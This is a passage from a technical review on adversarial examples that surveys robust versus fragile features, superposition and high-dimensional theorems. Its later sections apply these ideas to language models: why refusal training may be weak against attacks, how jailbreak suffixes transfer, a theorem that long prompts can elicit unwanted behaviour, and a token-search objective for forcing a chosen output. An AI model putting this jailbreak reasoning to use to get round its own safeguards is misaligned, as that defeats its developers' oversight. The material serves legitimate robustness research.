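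People recognise a cat by features such as its ears and tail, which a slight change to the pixels cannot remove. Ordinary training does not favour these features over other predictive patterns, because it rewards accuracy and any predictive pattern improves accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues ran two experiments to show that real photographs also contain useful patterns that slight pixel changes can remove, and that networks learn them.

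They first tried to remove the fragile patterns from the CIFAR-10 training set. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it much as it did to the original. They gave the adjusted picture the original's label. The features that the adversarially trained network used still predicted the label, while other patterns came mostly from the unrelated photograph and did not. They then trained a new network on these "robustified" pictures, without any attacks, and tested it on the standard test photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one.

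| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on pictures made with the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on pictures made with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

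The budgets limit the overall distance between the original picture and the altered one. A budget of 0.5 allows a change of about two colour steps per value if the attacker spreads it evenly. At a budget of 0.25, the new data raised accuracy under attack from 4.49% to 48.20%, even though the final training included no attacks, so the training method cannot be the whole cause. But the experiment does not offer a way to avoid adversarial training, because much of the adversarially trained network's robustness was lost, and that network had learned which features to keep by training on attacked pictures.

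For the other experiment, they built a training set in which only the fragile patterns predicted the label. They changed each photograph slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled it with that class. A photograph that still plainly showed a cat might be labelled "deer". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

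With randomly chosen new classes, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and 87.9% on a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. Every label had looked wrong or random to a person, so the network must have learned something from the small changes that also holds in real photographs.

The random version has a loophole because a small change can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the new class, and a network could learn from that. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) investigated this effect, which Ilyas and colleagues say adds a small amount of accuracy. To close the loophole, Ilyas and colleagues gave every class a fixed new label, so that all cats became deer and all deer became dogs. A network that learned from visible shapes would then call a real deer a dog. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the restricted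 ImageNet.

The relabelled pictures also help explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on pictures they had altered to fool one network. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples, which is consistent with separate networks learning the same fragile patterns.

### Adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern

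Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples can also be plain errors. He searched for changes to a picture that would fool one network but not ten others trained separately on the same task. The search succeeded 98.6% of the time at the usual 8-step budget. Only 0.8% of the resulting pictures fooled a newly trained network into the same wrong class, compared with 52.1% for a standard attack.

He then repeated the relabelling experiment with his own pictures. A new network trained on standard adversarial examples classified 23.7% of real photographs correctly. One trained on his pictures classified 2.5% correctly, below the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned from the visible shapes and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time. His changes had fooled the original network without containing anything that would help to recognise a real photograph.

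Even with the standard attack, Nakkiran's network gave the shifted label more often (40.4%) than the true one. When he limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel, the network gave the true label more often, 33.2% to 27.3%. So whether a network prefers fragile patterns to visible ones depends on the set-up, and the experiments are stronger evidence that useful fragile patterns exist than that networks generally prefer them.

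The black and white pictures show how such errors can arise. Nakkiran gave about 10% of them the wrong label and trained a standard image network on 10,000 pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test picture. The same network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data. To memorise the wrong labels, the fully trained network had to change its output sharply between very similar pictures. The nearest-neighbour classifier with $k=1$ fails for much the same reason.

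In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing errors such as overfitting would not eliminate adversarial examples, because the useful but fragile patterns would remain. They also thought Nakkiran's result supported their view, since the images that failed to transfer were also the ones from which a new network learned nothing.

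Despite their papers' opposing titles, both sides accept that standard attacks exploit patterns that help with real photographs and that other attacks exploit mere errors. They disagree about the definition of non-robust features, which Nakkiran considers vacuous because every data distribution has such features under it. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the definition does not fully capture what they have in mind. The experiments do not show how much of a typical network's vulnerability comes from predictive patterns and how much comes from errors. The split matters in practice because cleaner labels and less overfitting should reduce errors but would leave a fragile pattern just as predictive as before.

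### Features that share dimensions

A layer of a neural network represents its input as a list of numbers, called activations. If the list has $d$ numbers, it has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. Networks appear to represent many more features than that by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ (of length 1) and strength $a_i$. If the network reads off feature $j$ along its direction, it gets

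$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It normally stays small because most features are absent from any given input.

Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.05 in one direction or the other. If five of them are present at full strength and their effects have random signs, the interference is about 0.11, which is too small to matter. An attacker who shifts all 1,000 by 0.02, each in the harmful direction, produces interference of $1{,}000\times0.02\times0.05=1$, and the network responds as though feature $j$ were fully present. Small effects accumulate as before, but here they accumulate across the network's internal features, which may be unrelated to the one under attack.

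Elhage and colleagues linked superposition to adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to measure how many features share each dimension. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to speculate about how much this explains adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks packed in more of them and became easier to attack. When they trained the networks to resist attacks, the packing decreased. Vulnerability depended on the arrangement of the features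 as well as their number, and it dropped when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions.

Nobody knows the true list of features in ResNet18, a full-sized image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which tries to rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time, and found that it made smaller errors on more robust versions of the classifier. They took this as a sign of less superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, objects that the measure has untested confounds. The smaller errors also fit the non-robust-feature account equally well. If adversarial training makes a network drop fragile patterns, the network has fewer features to store, and its activations become easier to rebuild.

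Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that interference alone can cause failures, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their networks had to add up the evidence for each class and name the class with the largest total. Because this task has an exact answer, they could recompute the correct class after every change and count an attack only if that class had stayed the same. A network that did the sums exactly could not be fooled, but theirs had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. Attacks succeeded against networks that were over 95% accurate on ordinary inputs.

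Stevinson and colleagues also predicted which change to an input would do the most damage, based on how the classes overlapped. A standard attack found almost the same changes. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction and 0 an unrelated one, the match was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. As separately trained networks arranged their features more alike, the rate at which attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. Attacks on image classifiers also showed the predicted structure, including some on classifiers without an artificially narrow layer. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and they present superposition as an addition to the existing explanations.

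### Vast pretraining data and small post-training sets

A language model learns most of its knowledge from a vast body of text and its refusals from a much smaller set of examples. The linear account gives no reason to expect one to be much more vulnerable than the other. Post-training adjusts the weights of the same network, which takes the same kind of input, so small effects can add up to change a factual answer as well as a refusal. The size of the change an attacker needs depends on how far the model's score is from the point where its answer would switch, which the account does not predict.

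If fragile patterns are the cause, the amount and variety of data matter more. A large enough body of writing will contain counterexamples to a pattern that fails in some kinds of text, and training will then give that pattern less weight. But a pattern that holds in almost all text will keep its weight however much data is added. Pretraining on more data should therefore remove accidental patterns and leave the fragile ones that really do predict the next word.

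A small set of refusals gives weaker protection. If nearly all the harmful requests in it are short and blunt, then shortness and bluntness predict refusal, and training on the set doesn't penalise a model for relying on them. Ilyas and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Schmidt and colleagues in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. A developer could then have plenty of data for good average behaviour but far too little to make the model behave well under attack.

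This suggests that refusal is more vulnerable to attack than knowledge. But the base model has already been trained on a great deal of text about weapons, fraud and cruelty, and a refusal that draws on those concepts could be more robust than the size of the post-training set suggests. Developers can also add adversarial examples to that set, so the comparison depends on what they include.

If interference is the cause, most of the vulnerability arises before post-training begins. Pretraining packs a huge number of concepts into a few thousand dimensions, and the feature that triggers a refusal has to share those dimensions. Even training on perfect examples of refusal would not remove the overlap. Gorton and Lewis's small networks packed in more features when each feature was rarer, so rare facts might be more vulnerable to attack than common ones. Training against attacks could reduce the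 packing, but would leave the model with less capacity for other concepts.

These differences matter to the argument that a jailbreak is weak evidence about the quality of post-training. That argument holds only to the extent that the particular failure has a general cause. An attack that works through interference inherited from pretraining would succeed even if post-training had gone well, and so would one that exploits a fragile pattern found in any realistic set of refusals. But an attack that works because the model memorised accidental features of one small set of refusals is evidence of a fault that better training could have avoided, like the fault in the network that memorised wrong labels.

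### From images to text

Most of this evidence comes from images and artificial data, and some of it does not carry over easily to text. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly, but has to replace a word or piece of a word whole. The linear account therefore predicts that text is harder to attack than images. The 2023 experiments by Carlini and colleagues fit this prediction, since their attacks through images worked far better than those through text. But the text attacks failed to find most of the adversarial inputs known to exist for GPT-2, so at least part of the difference comes from the difficulty of searching through text.

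When applied to text, the definition of a non-robust feature has to limit how an attacker can change the prompt. Without a limit, the attacker can replace a harmful request with a harmless one, which reverses every feature of the request, so no feature counts as robust. The definition is useful if changes must preserve what the user is asking for, but people then have to judge whether two prompts ask for the same thing.

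Superposition has a more direct counterpart in language models. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using activations with 4,096 numbers. The directions for the tokens cannot all be at right angles, so they can interfere with one another. However, their attacks were on artificial data and image classifiers, so the claim that interference makes jailbreaks work remains an inference.

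Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence from language models in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They used four post-trained models to study why a jailbreak optimised for one request sometimes works on another. Earlier research had found a direction in such models' activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and affects whether the model refuses. Ball and colleagues found that transfer depended mainly on how strongly a request activated this direction and how far the attack pushed the model's activations back along it. Similarity of meaning between the two requests explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

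This result could come from small internal shifts that accumulate along one direction, interference from unrelated features, or a fragile pattern that post-training tied to refusal. The measurements show what a successful attack does inside the model, but not which of these causes is responsible.

Ball and colleagues also note that jailbreaks often transfer between models with different designs and training data. In images, the adversarial examples that transferred were those containing useful patterns, while Nakkiran's examples, which exploited plain errors in one network, did not transfer to others. If the same holds for text, jailbreaks that transfer are unlikely to be accidents of a single training run. But developers may train their models on similar text and examples of refusal, so the models could share mistakes as well as useful patterns.

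A text version of the relabelling experiment would help separate these possibilities. Researchers could alter requests so that one model misclassifies them, train a second model on the altered requests with the labels the first model gave them, and test the second on ordinary requests. If it did well, the alterations would contain patterns that do distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If it learned nothing useful, the misclassifications would look more like the first model's own errors.

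## Has it been proved that every learned function must fail?

A theorem that every learned function fails would be false, because training can produce a function that gives the same answer to every input. If a program answers "dog" to every picture, an attacker can't change its answer by changing the picture. Such a program may even be quite accurate. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) gives the example of a collection with 95% dogs and 5% cats, where always answering "dog" is right 95% of the time with or without an attacker. Mathematicians have instead proved that accurate functions fail on certain kinds of task, and most of the disagreement is about whether real tasks are of those kinds.

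### Why errors lie close by in many dimensions

Suppose each input is a list of 3,072 numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph contains, and each number is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical input then has length $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$. Take any classifier at all, and let $E$ be the set of inputs it gets wrong. If $E$ has probability $\mu$, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a result from the 1970s, guarantees that

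$$P\big(\text{distance from } x \text{ to } E\le\epsilon\big)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\epsilon\big),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below $t$.

For a classifier that errs on 1% of inputs, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about $-2.33$. At $\epsilon=2.33$ the right-hand side is $\Phi(0)$, or one half, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error. At least 99% lie within 4.65. These distances are small compared with the length of a typical input, which is 55. A change of length 2.33, spread evenly across the input, moves each number by only 0.042.

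No placement of the errors can beat this bound. If the classifier errs only on the longest 1% of inputs, the errors begin at a length of about 57.1. Lengths hardly vary in so many dimensions, so a typical input only has to grow by about 1.6 to become an error. The errors are farthest from typical inputs when they fill a half-space, such as all inputs whose first number exceeds 2.33. A typical input has a first number near 0 and must move 2.33 to become an error, which is exactly the maximum the inequality allows.

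The number of dimensions matters because the typical length of an input grows with it, while the distance to the nearest error does not. In three dimensions the nearest error could also be 2.33 away, but a typical input has length 1.7, so the change would be larger than the input itself.

This argument applies only to classifiers that make some errors. Reducing the error rate helps slowly, since a rate of one in a million allows a median distance of 4.75 and one in a billion allows 6.0. The argument also assumes that the data spread out in all directions like a normal distribution, but photographs do not.

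Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a bound of this kind for a task they invented, which is to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 1.3. One network they trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million test points. They then ran an optimised search that moved each point only along its own sphere, so the correct answer never changed. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. If the network errs once in ten million points, the theorem limits the average distance to at most about 0.23, so no network with that error rate could have done much better.

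One of the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained had no errors for an attacker to find. It had a simpler design, whose boundary between the classes is always an ellipsoid, and with an unlimited supply of fresh training points it learned an ellipsoid that fits entirely between the two spheres. The same design trained on one million points had an estimated error rate far below one in a billion, but its ellipsoid was wrong along more than 300 of the 500 axes. When they started the network at a perfect solution and continued ordinary training, its average loss improved but adversarial examples appeared within about 1,000 steps, because training optimized average rather than worst-case performance.

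*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to any space with concentration of measure, meaning that every set holding at least half the probability lies close to almost everything else. Suppose errors have more than a negligible probability, but for at least half of the inputs, an attacker limited to changes of a certain size cannot reach one. Almost everything lies close to those safe inputs, so some error must lie within the attacker's reach of one of them, which is a contradiction. The attacker can therefore reach an error from more than half of all inputs, and by the same property, slightly larger changes extend this to almost all of them.

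The property holds for lists of independent items when distance counts how many items differ. This is the closest these theorems come to covering text. Suppose a prompt consists of 1,000 words drawn independently, and a classifier errs on 1% of such prompts. The inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use implies that replacing at most 73 words in each is enough to turn half of all prompts into errors. For prompts of 10,000 words, the figure is about 230, a smaller share of the text. But real words depend heavily on their neighbours, so the theorem does not cover real prompts.

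Experimenters can make the Gaussian assumption exactly true for photographs by adding the noise themselves. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, adding normally distributed noise to every pixel of individual test pictures. The inequality then limits how far a typical noisy version can be from an error, for any classifier. All five networks they tested, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, came close to the limit. Adversarial training made networks harder to attack on CIFAR-10, but mainly by reducing their error rate on noisy pictures.

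The inequality covers only the noisy versions. Ford and colleagues also found, however, that errors lay about as close to the clean pictures as they would for a linear classifier with the same error rate in noise. In one example, noise with a typical length of 31.4 made an ImageNet network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. A linear boundary with that error rate would lie 0.246 from the clean picture, and a targeted attack produced a picture that the network labelled a poodle at a distance of 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at 0.024. Much of these networks' vulnerability is therefore associated with their ordinary mistakes on noisy pictures, few of which a person would make.

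### Classes that fill the space

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do not assume any particular shape for the data. They consider pictures with $n$ values between 0 and 1, which form an $n$-dimensional cube, and a classifier that gives every point of the cube a label. For a class $c$ whose label covers at most half of the cube, a random member of the class is either already misclassified or within distance $\epsilon$ of a point with another label, with probability at least

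$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

$U_c$ is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, $U_c$ is 1, and at $\epsilon=1$ the probability is at least 99.97%. In 3,072 dimensions, two random points in the cube are typically about 23 apart, so a change of length 1 is small by comparison.

The difficulty is that $U_c$ can be enormous. Suppose the pictures in a class use only half the range of each pixel and are otherwise random noise. The class then occupies $2^{-3072}$ of the cube, so $U_c$ is $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$. The formula gives no guarantee until $\epsilon$ reaches about 18.4, but two typical pictures from the class are only about 11 apart. Real photographs occupy a far smaller fraction of the cube, because their neighbouring pixels resemble each other.

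Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures may have an enormous or even infinite $U_c$. They reply that one can add a little random noise to every pixel before attacking. This makes $U_c$ finite, but the example suggests that it would still be far too large for the formula to rule out a useful degree of robustness.

The theorem also counts any alteration that changes the label as adversarial, even if the new label is correct, so it applies to a perfect classifier too. If pictures of cats and dogs filled the cube, most pictures of cats would lie close to pictures of dogs, and a classifier that correctly told them apart would count as vulnerable. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates theorems of this type from those, like that of Mahloujifar and colleagues, in which the classifier must be wrong about the altered input. A perfect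 classifier is never wrong, so those theorems have to assume that the classifier makes some errors.

The guarantee is even weaker when the limit applies to the change in each pixel, as it does in most benchmarks. For large $n$, the cube theorem then guarantees almost nothing unless the class takes up a very small part of the cube, as each of ImageNet's thousand classes might. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly match their bound, so a better proof would not make the result much stronger.

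They also tested whether having more dimensions makes a network easier to fool. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. An ordinarily trained network was much easier to fool on the larger digits. But they proved that the best possible robustness grows in proportion to the picture's width, so the extra vulnerability came from the training. After adversarial training, doubling the width of the digits doubled the change an attacker needed, as the theorem predicts. CIFAR-10 photographs have about as many pixel values as digits enlarged to 56 by 56, yet networks were far more vulnerable on the photographs. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the pictures within each class. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

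### Data that permit a robust classifier

If different classes are separated by some minimum distance, a classifier exists that is both robust and accurate. Suppose every cat picture is at least $2r$ from every dog picture, and the classifier assigns each picture to the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a cat picture by less than $r$, it is still within $r$ of a cat picture and more than $r$ from any dog picture, so its label stays the same.

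Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) gave this proof in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* and measured the distances between differently labelled pictures in four standard image collections. In CIFAR-10, any two training photographs with different labels differ by at least 54 colour steps in some pixel. An attacker is usually allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 steps, so a cat picture and a dog picture could be turned into the same image only if they were within 16 steps of each other. In a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, the distance between the closest differently labelled pictures was 36 times the attack limit used there. The researchers first had to remove a handful of duplicates and very noisy pictures from two of the collections.

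If the classes are so close together that an attacker can turn a cat and a dog into the same picture, any classifier must get at least one of them wrong, however accurate it is on ordinary pictures. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses this kind of overlap to derive lower limits on the error rate under attack. Yang and colleagues report that other researchers calculated such limits for standard image collections and found that they allow an error rate of zero at the usual attack budgets.

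The measurements come from finite collections, so they can't rule out rare cats that look very like dogs. The classifier in the proof also depends on where every possible cat and dog lies, which no training set contains. It would keep answering "cat" even after small changes had made the picture look like a dog to people, as happened with some of the attacked photographs in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues. The proof establishes that a classifier can fit the labels in these collections without being fragile, but it doesn't provide a way to train one.

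Pal and colleagues derived a condition that data must meet for a robust classifier to exist. If a classifier tolerates changes of length $\epsilon$ on nearly all inputs in $n$ dimensions, then at least one class must have nearly all its members inside a region that takes up at most $e^{-n\epsilon}$ of the volume the classifier assigns to that class. With 3,072 dimensions, inputs of length at most 1 and changes of length 0.1, that fraction is about $10^{-133}$. The condition is less demanding than it sounds, because data with any regularity occupy a tiny part of a high-dimensional space. For example, halving the range of every pixel shrinks the volume by a factor of $10^{925}$.

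Small volume does not by itself guarantee that a robust classifier exists, since two classes could lie in the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore proved a companion result, that a robust classifier exists if each class lies mostly in its own region and the regions are far enough apart. In their example on a sphere, one class lies within 0.1 of a single point, most densely near that point, and the other class covers the rest. A flat cut through the sphere separates them robustly. The sphere theorem of Shafahi and colleagues does not apply to this case, because the first class's density has no upper limit. The two sets of results apply to different data and are compatible.

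Real images seem to fall mostly on the favourable side. Gilmer and colleagues looked for the set of errors, covering 1% of handwritten digits, that was farthest from the digits on average, and found one at an average distance of 6.59. For a standard network that misclassified 0.7% of the digits, the average distance was 1.3. A theorem based only on the error rate would also have to hold for the more distant set, so it could explain only a small part of the network's fragility. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration of measure from samples of real data and concluded that it is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

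Richardson and Weiss (2020) make a more direct comparison in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*. They generated realistic images from known probability distributions, so they could compute the most accurate classifier possible for each. For some of the distributions, they proved that this optimal classifier was robust. Convolutional networks trained on the same images were still vulnerable, while support vector machines with a suitable measure of similarity were robust. Both methods faced the same task in the same high dimension, so the networks' vulnerability must have come from their design or training.

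The most accurate classifier is not always robust, as *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) points out. The sum of 10,000 faint signals in the previous section was the best possible classifier for its data, yet a tiny change to each signal defeated it. Whether this counts as a failure again depends on the definition. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) defines the correct label for an altered input as the one the best classifier would give it, and under that definition accuracy and robustness do not conflict. This is reasonable when people supply the labels, but less so when the signals come from a medical test, because altering them does not change the patient's condition.

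### The cost of finding a robust classifier

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why every known classification algorithm is vulnerable:

- No robust classifier exists.
- A robust classifier exists, but learning it takes too much data.
- A reasonable amount of data would be enough, but the computation is intractable.
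- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

Human vision is one argument against the idea that no robust classifier exists, although nobody has been able to run the same attacks on people. Another is that a classifier could solve the two-spheres task robustly by measuring the length of each input, so the task did not force the vulnerable networks to fail.

A theorem in the same paper makes a shortage of data a less likely explanation. Suppose a learner has $N$ candidate classifiers and knows that one of them is robust. It can attack every candidate on the training examples and keep the one that makes the fewest errors. Bad candidates fail after few examples, so the number of examples needed grows only with $\log N$. For $2^{3072}$ candidates, that number would be roughly proportional to 3,072. The theorem doesn't bound the time needed to check every candidate, which in this case would exceed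 the age of the universe.

The result means little if the list of candidates is long enough. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of tasks in which the sign of one input, $x_d$, gives the label, and the remaining inputs form a pattern of plus and minus ones. A learner can reach 100% accuracy by reading only $x_d$. A perfectly robust classifier also exists for every task in the family. But if an attacker can erase $x_d$, a learner must rely on the other inputs, and any rule could connect those inputs to the label. With 100 such inputs there are $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$, and seeing the labels of some patterns reveals nothing about the others. More computing power could not make up for the missing examples. Real tasks have more structure than this, but nobody knows how much of it a learner can use.

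Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task that is easy to learn with a simple linear classifier, and for which a modest number of examples determines a robust classifier. Their main theorem is that finding even a slightly robust classifier for this task takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The proof covers algorithms that learn from averages over the data, including gradient descent, which is used to train most neural networks.

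A follow-up by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, replaced this restriction on the algorithm with a standard cryptographic assumption. In its new task, the robust classifier can withstand changes about as large as the inputs themselves, but learning it is still intractable. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) adds further tasks where a robust classifier exists but requires too much computation.

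The designers of these tasks deliberately hid the robust pattern, as a cipher hides a message. Nobody has proved that robust patterns are hidden this way in natural tasks, such as recognizing cats. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching robustness by scale alone would take an enormous amount of computing, which is at least consistent with robustness being computationally demanding. But they extrapolated from present methods, so their estimate fits equally well with the possibility that nobody has found the right algorithm.

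Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, put a price on robustness in parameters. They consider functions that fit their training labels more closely than the noise in the labels justifies. Their measure of fragility is the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the output changes as the input moves. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and $p$ parameters of moderate size, the Lipschitz constant must be at least about

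$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

leaving aside constant factors. A function with as many parameters as examples may be able to fit the labels, but in 3,072 dimensions its Lipschitz constant is then at least about 55. To bring the limit down to 1, it needs about $nd$ parameters, which for the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10 is 154 million.

This may help to explain why larger networks tend to be more robust. The theorem again assumes data that spread out in many directions, but real photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so the number of parameters they require is probably lower. Even a network with enough parameters can learn a fragile function, as most do. The theorem also does not apply to a function that does not fit the noise in its training data, which is a fair description of a language model trained only once on most of its text.

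### Networks that have learned nothing

A classifier can be fragile before it learns anything. Consider one that has 3,072 randomly chosen weights and classifies inputs by the sign of the weighted sum. For an input of length 55, the nearest input that gets the opposite sign is typically about 0.67 away, or 1.2% of the input's length. An attacker who knows the weights can therefore flip almost any answer by changing the input slightly.

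Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for networks with random weights whose layers get narrower from input to output. For most inputs $x$, a move of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ changes the sign of the output, and an attacker can find that move by following the gradient. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to a much wider range of network shapes, provided the number of layers stays fixed. They did so by showing that such networks are very close to linear over the relevant distances, which supports the account by Goodfellow and colleagues, at least in this case.

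Some limit on depth is necessary, because Bartlett and colleagues found that suitably deep random networks can compute a nearly constant function. Such networks are robust for the same reason as the program that always answers "dog". Two more recent papers, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), study convolutional networks.

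An untrained network has not learned any right answers, so "adversarial" here means only that a small change to the input flips the output. The theorems also do not cover the effect of training, which could remove this sensitivity, and adversarial training does remove some of it. But they make it harder to blame every failure on what a network learned, since gradient descent starts from a function that is already easy to flip, and nothing in particular pushes it to fix this. The 2025 paper also cites theorems by Vardi, Melamed and their colleagues which prove that adversarial examples exist in two-layer networks after training.

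### A theorem about prompts

Theorems about distances between pictures do not transfer to chatbots, where an attacker can write any prompt. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, took a different approach. They treat a language model as a mixture of two imaginary authors. One behaves badly and wrote a share $\alpha$ of all the text the model might produce, and the other behaves well and wrote the rest:

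$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+.$$

A prompt is then evidence about which author is writing. Suppose each sentence of a prompt is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to come from the bad author as from the good one. After $k$ such sentences, the odds that the bad author is writing are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,e^{\beta k},$$

and the model continues the text accordingly. If $\alpha$ is one in a million and $\beta$ is 1, it takes 14 sentences to make the bad author more likely than not, and 19 to reach odds of 99 to 1. The required length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. Training that makes bad behaviour a thousand times rarer would add about 7 sentences. Wolf and colleagues conclude that training which makes a behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model open to some prompt.

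The theorem assumes that the bad author exists as a distinct component of the model, that this author keeps behaving badly after a long prompt, and that every further sentence can add evidence for that author at a rate that never falls below some minimum. These assumptions make it much narrower than a proof that an attacker can make any behaviour certain. People sometimes cite it as such a proof because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text.

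A behaviour can have a small positive probability without satisfying these assumptions. For example, a model might add a swear word to one reply in a thousand, by a random draw that ignores the prompt. No prompt of any length would make swearing more likely. The assumptions require the bad author's text to differ from the good author's in ways that show up in the prompt, and whether it does for a particular behaviour in a particular model has to be tested by experiment.

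The conclusion also falls short of certainty. The theorem guarantees only that a long enough prompt brings the model's average behaviour as close as one likes to the bad author's average behaviour. If the bad author gives complete and accurate instructions for some crime in only 30% of texts, the theorem guarantees them in only about 30% of the model's responses. It does not guarantee any exact wording. The required prompt may also be too long for the model to read. With $\alpha = 10^{-1000}$ and $\beta = 1$, it would need about 2,300 sentences. If each sentence carried a hundredth as much evidence, it would need about 230,000, which is longer than most models accept.

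The proof does not depend on post-training or on the behaviour being harmful. If the bad author were instead confidently wrong about chemistry, the same mathematics would give a prompt after which the model gets its chemistry wrong.

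## Can a language model be made to produce any output?

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues is about kinds of behaviour, but an attacker may want a language model to write one particular text. Suppose the text consists of the tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$, and the attacker can choose a prompt $u$ of $k$ tokens from the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$. The task is to find

$$\max_{u\in\mathcal{V}^k}\ \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(t_i\mid u,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

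the highest probability that any such prompt can give to the whole text. Each factor is the probability of the next target token once the model has written the ones before it. If every factor is 0.9, a ten-token text has a probability of 35% and a hundred-token text about 0.003%. A model that always writes its likeliest next token is easier to control, because the attacker only has to make each target token the likeliest one when its turn comes.

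The formula has no term for harm, so the search works the same way whether the target is instructions for a crime, a made-up number or a line from a nursery rhyme. Post-training does not specifically teach models to refuse neutral targets, which makes those targets a good test of whether jailbreaks are one case of a more general weakness.

### Searching through tokens

The gradient predicts quite accurately what a slight change to a pixel will do, but an attacker on a language model has to replace whole tokens. The model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers, and a replacement token has a quite different list. The gradient predicts the effect of such a large change only roughly, so a search has to try many replacements and keep the ones that help. A replacement in one place can also change which token works best in another. Some sequences of tokens are useless as prompts because the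 same characters, typed as text, would split into different tokens.

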